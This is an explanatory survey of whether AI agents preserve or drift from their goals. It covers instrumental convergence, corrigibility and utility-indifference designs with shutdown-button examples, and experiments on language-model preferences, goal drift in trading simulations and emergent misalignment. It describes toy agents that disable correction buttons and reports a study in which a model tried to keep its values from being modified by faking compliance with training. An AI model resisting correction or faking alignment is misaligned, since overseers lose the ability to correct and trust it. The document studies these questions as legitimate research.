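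Who is right depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue, then leaving it half-painted because she lost interest overnight is a failure by the standard she holds on the first day. If she only wants to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time, she is no worse off after losing this one. Omohundro and Bostrom have the first kind of goal in mind. The critic's reply succeeds for that kind, because Marian has to use the goal she has when she decides about the button.

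Another participant in the discussion put the difference into symbols. Let Vₜ be the agent's way of valuing situations at time t, and sₜ the situation at that time. A realistic agent maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ), using its original values throughout, so it will protect them, whereas a hedonistic agent maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), so it will want values that are easy to satisfy. Southan found it plausible that people will build realistic agents, but replied that this is an extra assumption about their design. The timing objection shows that Omohundro and Bostrom need the third premise to reach the conclusion they wanted about almost any advanced agent, however alien.

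### How strong a reason, and for which agents?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what instrumental rationality implies about an agent with desires drawn at random. He found that such an agent would be biased towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and also towards leaving less to chance and keeping more options open. He did not find a bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

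Suppose an agent can later choose between two outcomes if it keeps its desires, but will get a third outcome if it changes them. If its present desires are equally likely to rank the three outcomes in any order, it will prefer the third outcome one time in three. Two thirds of such agents will therefore keep their desires and one third will change them, which is a bias toward keeping them. If keeping their desires lets them choose from nine outcomes instead of two, nine tenths will keep them.

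One critic objected that Gallow's models contain no actions like gathering resources or improving technology. Gallow answered that he wanted to prove things about every model, not about one particular decision. His answer allows for stronger biases in the real world, where money and energy are useful for many purposes, but anyone who claims these biases exist has to argue from facts about the world as well as from rationality.

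*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. The paper says this about self-preservation, but it also applies to goal preservation. If the workshop agent also wants to obey its owner, and loses 150 points for disobeying, it will let the owner change its goal, because resisting would score 100 − 150 = −50 and accepting would score 0. Sharadin (2024) argues that the usual philosophical accounts of what it means to promote a goal also fail to support the more alarming conclusions.

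More basically, trained systems may not maximise a fixed utility function at all. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to find blue things and shoot them with a laser. The robot does not compare possible futures, so it would have no reason to stop an engineer from changing its program, even though an observer might say that it wants to minimise the amount of blue in the world. Similarly, the program that always ordered coffee from the first supplier on the list need not have any goal to protect.

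Omohundro expects advanced systems to make themselves behave more like rational economic agents over time. One reason might be that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources, as the stamp collector lost money. Bostrom is more cautious about the parallel case of inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by leaving some inconsistencies uncorrected. The argument for goal preservation therefore applies best to systems that plan ahead and compare outcomes by a lasting standard, and only experiments can show how far a particular trained system does so.

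### Designing an agent that accepts correction

If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it has a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents and refer to work on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible agent lets its designers correct it or shut it down.

Suppose the workshop's designers realise they may have wanted B all along. They install a button that changes the agent's goal from A to B, and there is an even chance they will press it. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects to make 50 A. If it can disable the button by giving up 10 A, it expects to make 90, so it disables the button.

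The designers could add a bonus for a press, but the size of the bonus matters. If a press is worth 120 points in total, the agent prefers it to making 100 A and has a reason to provoke one, perhaps by making faulty products. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, sets the bonus so that the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press:

- If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U₁, which here counts A.
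- If somebody presses it, its utility is U₂ + f, where U₂ counts B.
- The bonus f is the expected value of U₁ if nobody presses the button, minus the expected value of U₂ if somebody does.

If the agent would make 100 A when the button isn't pressed and 70 B when it is, f is 30 and both cases are worth 100. Giving up 10 A to disable the button would reduce the agent's score to 90, so it leaves the button alone.

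But the agent also has no reason to maintain the button. If maintaining it uses materials that could make one A, the agent scores 99 by keeping the button and 100 by removing it, so it removes it. For the same reason, it would leave the button out of any machines it builds to help it, if that saved materials.

The agent also has no reason to prepare for the button to be pressed. Suppose that spending 1 A on tools now would let it make 70 B after a press, while without them it could make only 10. The bonus would be 30 with the tools and 90 without them, which makes up the difference, so the agent doesn't buy them. When the designers then press the button, they get 10 B instead of 70.

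Another problem arises if the agent calculates the bonus using only the cases in which nobody presses the button. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the agent would make 150 A in a good year and 50 in a bad one, for an average of 100. If it can get the designers to press the button in every bad year and never in a good one, the cases without a press will all be good years. Its expected score then rises to 150, although production has not improved. The designers can avoid this by basing the bonus on what would have happened in the same year without a press, but the agent would still neglect the button and the tools.

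Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button, would shut down properly if the button was pressed, and would pass this behaviour on to any systems it built. In 2015 they reported that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. A participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also believed that attempts to formalise an agent indifferent to changes in its goals had so far failed.

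Designers can also make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey and illustrates it with a delivery drone that does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one for each address, and can give up a little utility to find out where the customer is.

Suppose a delivery to the right address is worth 1 and finding out which address is right subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges everything by its present mixture of the two functions, a delivery to either address is worth 0.5, and finding out first reduces this to 0.4, so the drone doesn't find out. Under Dewey's rule, the drone scores each future using the weights it would have after learning what it would learn in that future. Finding out first is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the drone does it.

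Scoring by later weights brings back some of the hedonistic agent's problem. If the drone takes the customer's address from a record it can edit, and the customer's workplace is easier to reach, it gains by changing the record to say the customer is there. The designers could instead give the drone one fixed goal, to deliver the parcel to wherever the customer really is. It would then want to learn the address for the same reason the woman choosing between the beach and the museum would want to know about free admission, and it would gain nothing by editing the record. But if the customer had wanted the parcel left with a neighbour, the fixed goal would be wrong, and the drone would have a reason to resist the designers' attempts to change it.

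## Do the goals of present AI systems change over time?

Most of today's AI agents run on a language model, a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use it. The context changes during a run. It contains the operator's instructions, the messages so far and the results of the agent's own actions. An agent can therefore behave quite differently at the end of a long run than at the start, although its policy is the same.

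People who say that an AI system's goals have changed may mean that its answers vary with the wording of a question, that it has departed from its assigned goal during a long run, or that further training has lastingly changed its behavior. For example, an office might use a language model to buy coffee as cheaply as possible. To test the effect of wording, the office can ask the model the same question in several ways, each in a new conversation, and repeat each version many times because the model chooses its words partly at random. To detect goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a run, the office has to compare late orders with early ones, and with orders from a run in which nobody pressed the model to buy anything else. To detect a lasting change, it has to compare the model before and after training, on matters that the training did not cover. Starting a new conversation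 with the original instructions removes goal drift, but doesn't undo changes that training made to the model's weights.

### Coherent answers to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim that large language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only allowed answers. They usually asked each question ten times with the options in each order, then looked for a utility function that fitted the answers.

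Because the answers vary, their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should pick x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

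The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the stamp collector's, compared with a quarter if answers were chosen by coin flips. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made choices that implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference when asked outright. Its choices between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later also fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, the same kind of discounting that led the woman in the prize example to abandon her plan to wait.

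Mazeika and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, gave the same rankings when the questions changed in ways that should not matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long extracts from software projects. The average utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the rankings are not just accidents of phrasing. But the models are likely to rate a fall in world poverty far above an asteroid impact in any version of the question, and gaps that large keep a correlation high even if rewording reverses many close comparisons.

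### When the wording matters

Models sometimes reverse their choice between two closely matched options. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the researchers described the second patient first, one Claude 3.5 model changed its choice in 36% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 7%. Removing the earlier cases from the conversation had the same effect on each model.

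Mazeika and colleagues also found such order effects, and removed them by averaging each model's answers over both orders. If a model answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, they count it as picking each outcome half the time, which makes it indifferent. They support this by showing that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict held-out choices better. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a ranking, but a hospital that asked a model about two patients only once would still get an answer that depended on the order in which it listed them.

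Other researchers have questioned attempts to measure a model's values with surveys. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's apparent agreement with a particular culture comes from the model or from how researchers ask the questions. They concluded that survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work in which questions with the same meaning drew different answers, including in moral dilemmas.

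Some changes of wording also change what a model is asked to do. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could resolve a dilemma by choosing one side, a compromise or a new approach to the problem. The original instructions asked them to consider ethics, feasibility and how well each option resolved the conflict. With neutral instructions, all 12 chose a compromise or a new approach less often. Dietrich and List would expect this even from an agent with a fixed weighing relation, because the two sets of instructions make different properties salient.

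A model can also rank options consistently and still put inconsistent values on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about that person's preferences between flights, apartments or hotels. In some questions they asked for the most the person would pay for one option, and in others how much one option's price would have to change before the person was indifferent between it and another.

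For example, suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $200 for one hotel and $260 for another, and both cost $150. It should then answer that the second could become $60 more expensive before the traveller stopped preferring it. If it answers $30, no single utility function measured in dollars fits both answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, and averaging repeated answers did not remove them. People showed a similar conflict when they chose one bet but asked a higher price for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked models for choices rather than sums of money, and asked what the model itself would prefer, so the finding doesn't refute theirs. But it does make it risky to infer a single scale of value from answers to different kinds of question.

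### Do the preferences affect anything else?

People often work harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They used seven models, including several from 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so these newer models also had coherent rankings.

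Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that it was competing to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models compared the two entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
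|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, rather than low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort, rather than none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, rather than no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The other comparisons rule out some simple explanations for this result. They show that the models could do better work, that the judges could recognise it, and that the stated consequence could affect quality, since a harmful cause led to worse entries.

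Mazeika and colleagues had reported that the largest models named their highest-utility option in answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But answering such a question still involves making a choice. Zhou and Ackerman looked for the preference in a different activity and did not find it. These results give good reason not to assume of language models, as economists usually do of people, that a preference revealed in one setting will operate in another. A change in a model's forced-choice ranking would therefore be weak evidence of a change in what it will do.

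### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Researchers who study goal drift give an agent a goal and watch whether it keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each quarter the agent received news and prices and could buy or sell shares. The researchers instructed it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and they arranged the market so that no share served both goals.

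In some runs, the researchers put the agent under pressure. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were doing better, or receive an email from a pension trustee complaining about returns. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal. The main drift score is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in suitable companies without pressure, minus the share it invested in them under pressure. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

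The researchers tested four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After 30 quarters under pressure, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the researchers told agents that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other consideration, drift fell sharply in every case.

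Some of these scores may not measure a loss of the assigned goal. The pressure worked best when a message appealed to the agent's helpfulness, honesty or concern about harm, which developers try to instil through training. An agent that aimed throughout to do what the fund's owners would want could have read the emails as new information about their wishes. Its preference for profitable shares would then have been derived, like the coffee drinker's preference for ordering tea after she heard that coffee would spoil her sleep. The stronger instructions left less room for this interpretation, which may be why they worked.

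Arike and colleagues also tested whether an agent can return to its main goal after pursuing another one. They told it to make money until the fund reached a certain size and then to reduce emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Longer first phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares in 240 runs and only occasionally failed to sell ones it already held. Across the models, failing to sell unsuitable shares was more common than buying them.

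To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. This mostly produced much less drift, so the distance between the instructions and the later decisions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of replaced replies. They propose that a model tends to continue whatever pattern of behaviour fills its context, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

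### Drift that passes from one agent to another

The scores from 2024 are out of date. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more explicit instructions and newer models, most of them from 2025. Under pressure for 30 quarters, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero on a scale where 1 means the whole budget is in the wrong shares.

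Menon and colleagues then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model take over for ten more quarters. In another test, they left the model's own record in place but edited its instructions after 15 quarters, replacing profits with emissions. In the last test, they removed the pressure, and a user told the agent to pursue the opposite of the goal in the operator's instructions. "Thinking" versions of a model write out reasoning before they act.

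| Model | Taking over the drifting run | After an edit to its instructions | When a user contradicts the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Return to the assigned goal | Adopt the new goal | Always follow the operator |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
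| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifts to some extent | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the operator more often than the standard version |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps the old goal | Follows the operator more often than any model except the GPTs |

No single trait explains the results in the table. Qwen3-235B usually sides with the operator in an open conflict, yet it adopts another agent's drift and misses an edit to its instructions. Resisting drift also differs from resisting change. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps buying profitable shares after the operator has asked for low emissions, it acts consistently with its past but ignores its present goal.

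The takeover test under pressure relied on a single run by GPT-4o mini, and results varied considerably between repetitions, so the differences between models are less certain than the problem itself. In Menon and colleagues' runs where the goal changed midway, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal after a 32-quarter first phase. Most models recovered well in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

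These experiments included no model released in 2026. Each gave the agent only two possible goals, and the right action was usually obvious. Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. The near-zero scores of newer models therefore show that they pass an easy test. The takeover results matter more for offices where several agents work in turn on one task, since an agent that would not have drifted alone may continue the mistakes of the one before it.

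### Does drift level off?

If small departures from a goal simply added up, every long conversation would eventually go wrong. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that they do not add up in this way. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities that GPT-4.1 gave when it had the user's original goal in front of it. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

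D = Σ q × ln(q/p), adding over every possible token,

where q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is GPT-4.1's. If GPT-4.1 is evenly split between "yes" and "no" and the tested model gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the two models agree exactly, D is 0.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

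Here g is the systematic tendency to move towards or away from the reference, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. Whether D levels off depends on g. Suppose g(D) = 6 − 0.3D. Starting from 0, D rises to 6, then 10.2, then 13.1, in ever smaller steps. At 20, g is zero, so D stays there apart from random variation. If reminders took off an average of 0.6 per turn, D would settle at 18. A single reminder would help only briefly. If it cut D from 20 to 15, D would rise to 16.5 after one turn and 17.6 after two.

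The tests used three older open models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a text in a formal style while new messages asked for a chattier one. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline. Over about ten turns, divergence fluctuated around a level and did not keep growing. Reminding the models of the goal at turns four and seven lowered the estimated level for the smaller Llama model from 20.4 to 17.6, though in some cases drift resumed afterwards.

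Dongre and colleagues estimated these levels by regressing the change in D on its current value, and they took a negative slope as a sign of a force pulling the model back. But random variation alone produces a negative slope, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. With noisy readings, the slope could be negative even if D were rising slowly, so a negative slope over ten turns cannot rule out slow growth over hundreds.

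A stable level can also be a bad one. An agent that has moved the whole fund into the wrong shares stops drifting because it has no money left to move. Two models with the same goal can also choose different words, which raises D even if neither has departed from the goal. The effect of reminders is more useful evidence, because another language model that judged the replies also rated them higher when the researchers had restated the goal.

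### A changed goal or a lost place

An agent that does the wrong thing late in a run may still have the right goal. Suppose the office's agent has instructions to buy cheap coffee until it has spent £500, and then only organic coffee. If it keeps buying cheap coffee after spending £500, it may have dropped the second instruction, or it may have lost count of what it has spent.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how easily a model can lose count. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, processed 400 records one at a time and numbered each answer. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model processed individual records about as well as before. Serval also added 10 to the model's own record of the count, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the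 false number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

Serval's experiment did not measure goals, as Serval acknowledges, but it suggests a way to separate the two explanations for the office agent's behaviour. If telling the agent only that it has spent £510 makes it switch to organic coffee, it had lost track of its spending but still had its goal. If it switches only when someone repeats the instruction about organic coffee, it had stopped acting on the goal. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents fit neither description, because they identified the right goal and spent new money accordingly but failed to sell the shares they already held.

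*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) makes a related distinction between "commitment drift", in which the agent no longer acts on its plan, and "binding drift", in which it still has the plan but applies it to the wrong object. The office's agent would show binding drift if it remembered to buy organic coffee but ordered the wrong product. Arjmandi built an agent for simple video games in which ordinary program code stored the plan and tracked the objects. Switching off the stored plan raised the rate of commitment drift from 0 to 100%, while the rate of binding drift stayed at zero.

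The distinction is useful, but the experiment is weak evidence that real agents drift in two separate ways. The main result comes from one game and only two usable runs without the stored plan. The code made binding errors nearly impossible, so their absence was expected. In the runs without the stored plan, Arjmandi scored the agent against a plan that the full system would have made and that the agent never saw. A score of 100% therefore shows only that the agent did not follow that plan unaided. It does not show that the agent gave up a goal it had held. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs.

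### Assigned goals and final goals

Tests of goal drift use goals that an operator assigns in a sentence or two. Arike and colleagues chose such goals because agents usually get their goals that way, and they leave open whether their findings apply to goals that a model acquires in training. An agent that keeps reducing emissions for a hundred quarters may only be following instructions, so its final goal, if it has one, could be to do what the operator asks.

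Menon and colleagues' tests with edited instructions provide a little evidence on this. GPT-5.1 stopped pursuing profits as soon as the operator's text changed, which suggests that profit was never its final goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profits, but they may have missed the edit or continued the pattern of their earlier trades, so this does not show that profit was their final goal. The agents' own reports do not resolve the question either. In Arike and colleagues' runs, agents that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal at the end, but a model that continues a pattern in its trades may also continue it when describing them. Inferring an objective from behaviour is difficult for other reasons too, even when the behaviour is perfectly regular.

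### Lasting change through training

Further training, or fine-tuning, alters a model's weights and so can change its behaviour in every later conversation. Mazeika and colleagues used fine-tuning to replace a model's preferences on purpose. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model answer as six Americans with different backgrounds, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of the training.

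The training clearly changed the model's answers, and its political leanings on a separate set of policies became weaker. The rise to 90.6% is less impressive because the held-out questions paired outcomes from the same list of 373 as the training questions, so a model that had learnt how the assembly ranked each outcome could answer most of them. It is also unclear how far the new preferences would guide other behaviour. In open-ended questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% after.

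Training can also change much more than its designers intend. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. Some of the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security, so the flawed code alone does not explain the change. Later researchers produced similar changes by training models on other narrow material, including bad medical advice.

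This is better evidence of a lasting change than anything in the trading simulations, because the behaviour appeared in new conversations and on subjects outside the training. But it does not show that the models acquired a new final goal. Harmful answers to many unrelated questions could come from a goal of causing harm, or from imitating the kind of character who would hide flaws in someone's code. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether the models pursue harm consistently, both when it takes planning and when imitating such a character would lead them to act differently.

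Training may also appear to change a model's preferences without doing so. Arike and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that a language model sometimes tried to keep its values from being modified, without being told to. Such a model may go along with its training to avoid being changed. This resembles the goal preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but it occurred only some of the time and does not show that language models in general have lasting goals.

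Mazeika and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same tendency when they asked models about futures in which the models' preferences would be reversed. Larger models ranked the more drastic reversals lower. The researchers note that this is not active resistance, and Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that such a ranking would affect what a model does. Greenblatt and colleagues' finding raises a more practical problem for developers, because when a model gives the desired answers after training, the training may have changed its preferences or only taught it when to act as if they had changed. Asking more questions like those used in training will not show which.

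## Can an agent's objectives be inferred from its choices if they may change?

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started with a policy and looked for reward functions that would make it the best one. Revealed preference theory similarly infers preferences from purchases, but in inverse reinforcement learning an action can also change the situation in which the agent makes its next choice.

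### One policy, many rewards

The observer needs to know which situations, or states, the agent can be in, what it can do in each, how likely each action is to lead to each later state, and how much the agent discounts the future. The observer also needs the agent's policy, or at least a record of what it did. From this information, the observer infers a reward for each state, or for each action in each state.

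Suppose a woman is either at home or at a café, and every hour she can stay or move. From home she always goes to the café, and once there she stays. This policy is optimal if her reward is 1 for each hour at the café and 0 for each hour at home. It is also optimal if her reward is 0 at the café and −1 at home, which would mean she only dislikes being at home. It is optimal even if her reward is 0 everywhere, since every policy is then equally good.

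The difference matters if a park opens nearby and an hour there has a reward of 0. If she likes the café, she will stay there, but if she only dislikes being at home, the park will suit her just as well. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that finding some reward function that fits is often not enough, because observers want to predict what the agent will do when its circumstances change.

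Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of 0 everywhere, under which all policies do equally well. But it is only a convention for choosing among the rewards that fit, and the observed behaviour doesn't show that the chosen reward is the right one.

### What noisy choices add

People do not always choose what is best for them, so many methods assume that they are noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. The probability of an action a is then

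P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)), adding over every available action b.

V is the value of an action, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. If coffee is worth 2.2 more than tea to the woman and β is 1, she orders coffee 90% of the time. Because she sometimes orders tea by mistake, an observer who knows β can work out how much more she values coffee. If she ordered coffee every time, the observer could tell only that she ranks it higher.

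Even with β known and a perfectly known policy, the observer cannot separate present enjoyment from concern about the future. Cao and colleagues prove that for a policy π, and for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward function

f(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy. Here T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The function v is the value of being in each state, and the observer can choose it freely. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers.

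For example, suppose the woman orders coffee on half of her evenings and tea on the other half. Coffee leaves her tired the next day and tea leaves her rested. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, at least two sets of preferences fit these choices. She may enjoy the drinks equally and not mind being tired. Or she may enjoy coffee 1.8 more than tea but value a rested day 2 more than a tired one, so the discounted benefit of rest, 0.9 × 2, exactly offsets her extra enjoyment of coffee.

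A change in her circumstances can distinguish these explanations. If the café starts serving decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same, the first explanation predicts that she will order it instead of tea half the time, and the second predicts 86% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two policies derived from the same reward function, under sufficiently different discount rates or environments, determine that function up to an added constant. But the observer has to assume that the woman's tastes did not change between the two sets of choices. If the café introduced decaffeinated coffee a year later, she might order it 86% of the time because she had come to like coffee more.

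Stable tastes can also make a reward identifiable within a single environment. Suppose the observer watches the woman for many working weeks, and she can sleep late on Saturdays, so a bad night on Friday does her no harm. She orders coffee half the time on Thursdays and 86% of the time on Fridays. If her reward function is the same every day, the observer can infer from Friday's orders that she enjoys coffee 1.8 more than tea, and from Thursday's that she minds being tired on Friday. If it can differ from day to day, she may not mind being tired and may like coffee better on Fridays.

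Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify a reward function up to a constant if the function stays fixed over a finite period, the observer knows the reward at the end, and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied states. If the reward can depend on the date, the observer can choose a different value function for every date, so even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward.

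Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what other kinds of evidence would leave open if the observer had unlimited amounts of each:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change in rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational choices | How to divide value between present and future, and between the possible outcomes of an action |
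| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, more than that |

The noisy comparisons determine this much only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. An assistant that only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned can tolerate most of the ambiguity in the table.

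Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. Suppose coffee is followed by a good night half the time. A reward of 10 for coffee with a good night and −10 for coffee with a bad one averages 0, so it fits the woman's orders as well as a reward of 0 in both cases. If weaker coffee raises the chance of a good night to 90%, the first reward averages 8 and the second still averages 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly may imply almost anything about the new environment. A result this strong requires rewards that depend on what follows an action, as they do in this example.

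### Mistakes or preferences?

A woman who smokes every day may value smoking and plan well, or value her health and plan badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent an agent by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

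Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. So if the observer assumes nothing about the planner, the woman's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Watching her in new environments helped with the decaffeinated coffee, but it may not help here because she may plan badly in those too. An assistant that tries to act for her has a similar problem, because whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

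The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They describe three pairs that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
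- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else

Suppose the shortest program for the smoker's policy takes 1,000 bits, and simple operations such as applying a planner to a reward function take at most 20. Any pair that fits her behaviour can generate her policy, so it must take at least 980 bits. The three pairs above can be built from her policy, so they take at most 1,020. They are therefore about as simple as possible, but we learn nothing useful from them about what she wants. The second pair works like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever someone chose on each date.

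A sensible account of what she wants would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases and how strong each one is. This is a conjecture by Armstrong and Mindermann, who also point to people's disagreements about what is rational. But even if the sensible account were short, an account in which she wants the opposite and her planner minimises reward would be at most a few bits longer, so simplicity could not distinguish the two. The argument assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account was shortest, but they would have to know that account already.

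The remaining option is to assume something about the planner or the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. So the theorem does not show that inferring preferences is hopeless.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that the agent is noisily rational but may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, which can lead it to abandon a plan to wait for a larger prize. The paper's program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discount rates and calculates how probable each is, given what the agent did.

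In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she is a naive chooser, she may prefer the café but have failed to foresee the temptation. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be a sophisticated chooser who foresaw the temptation, but if her route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

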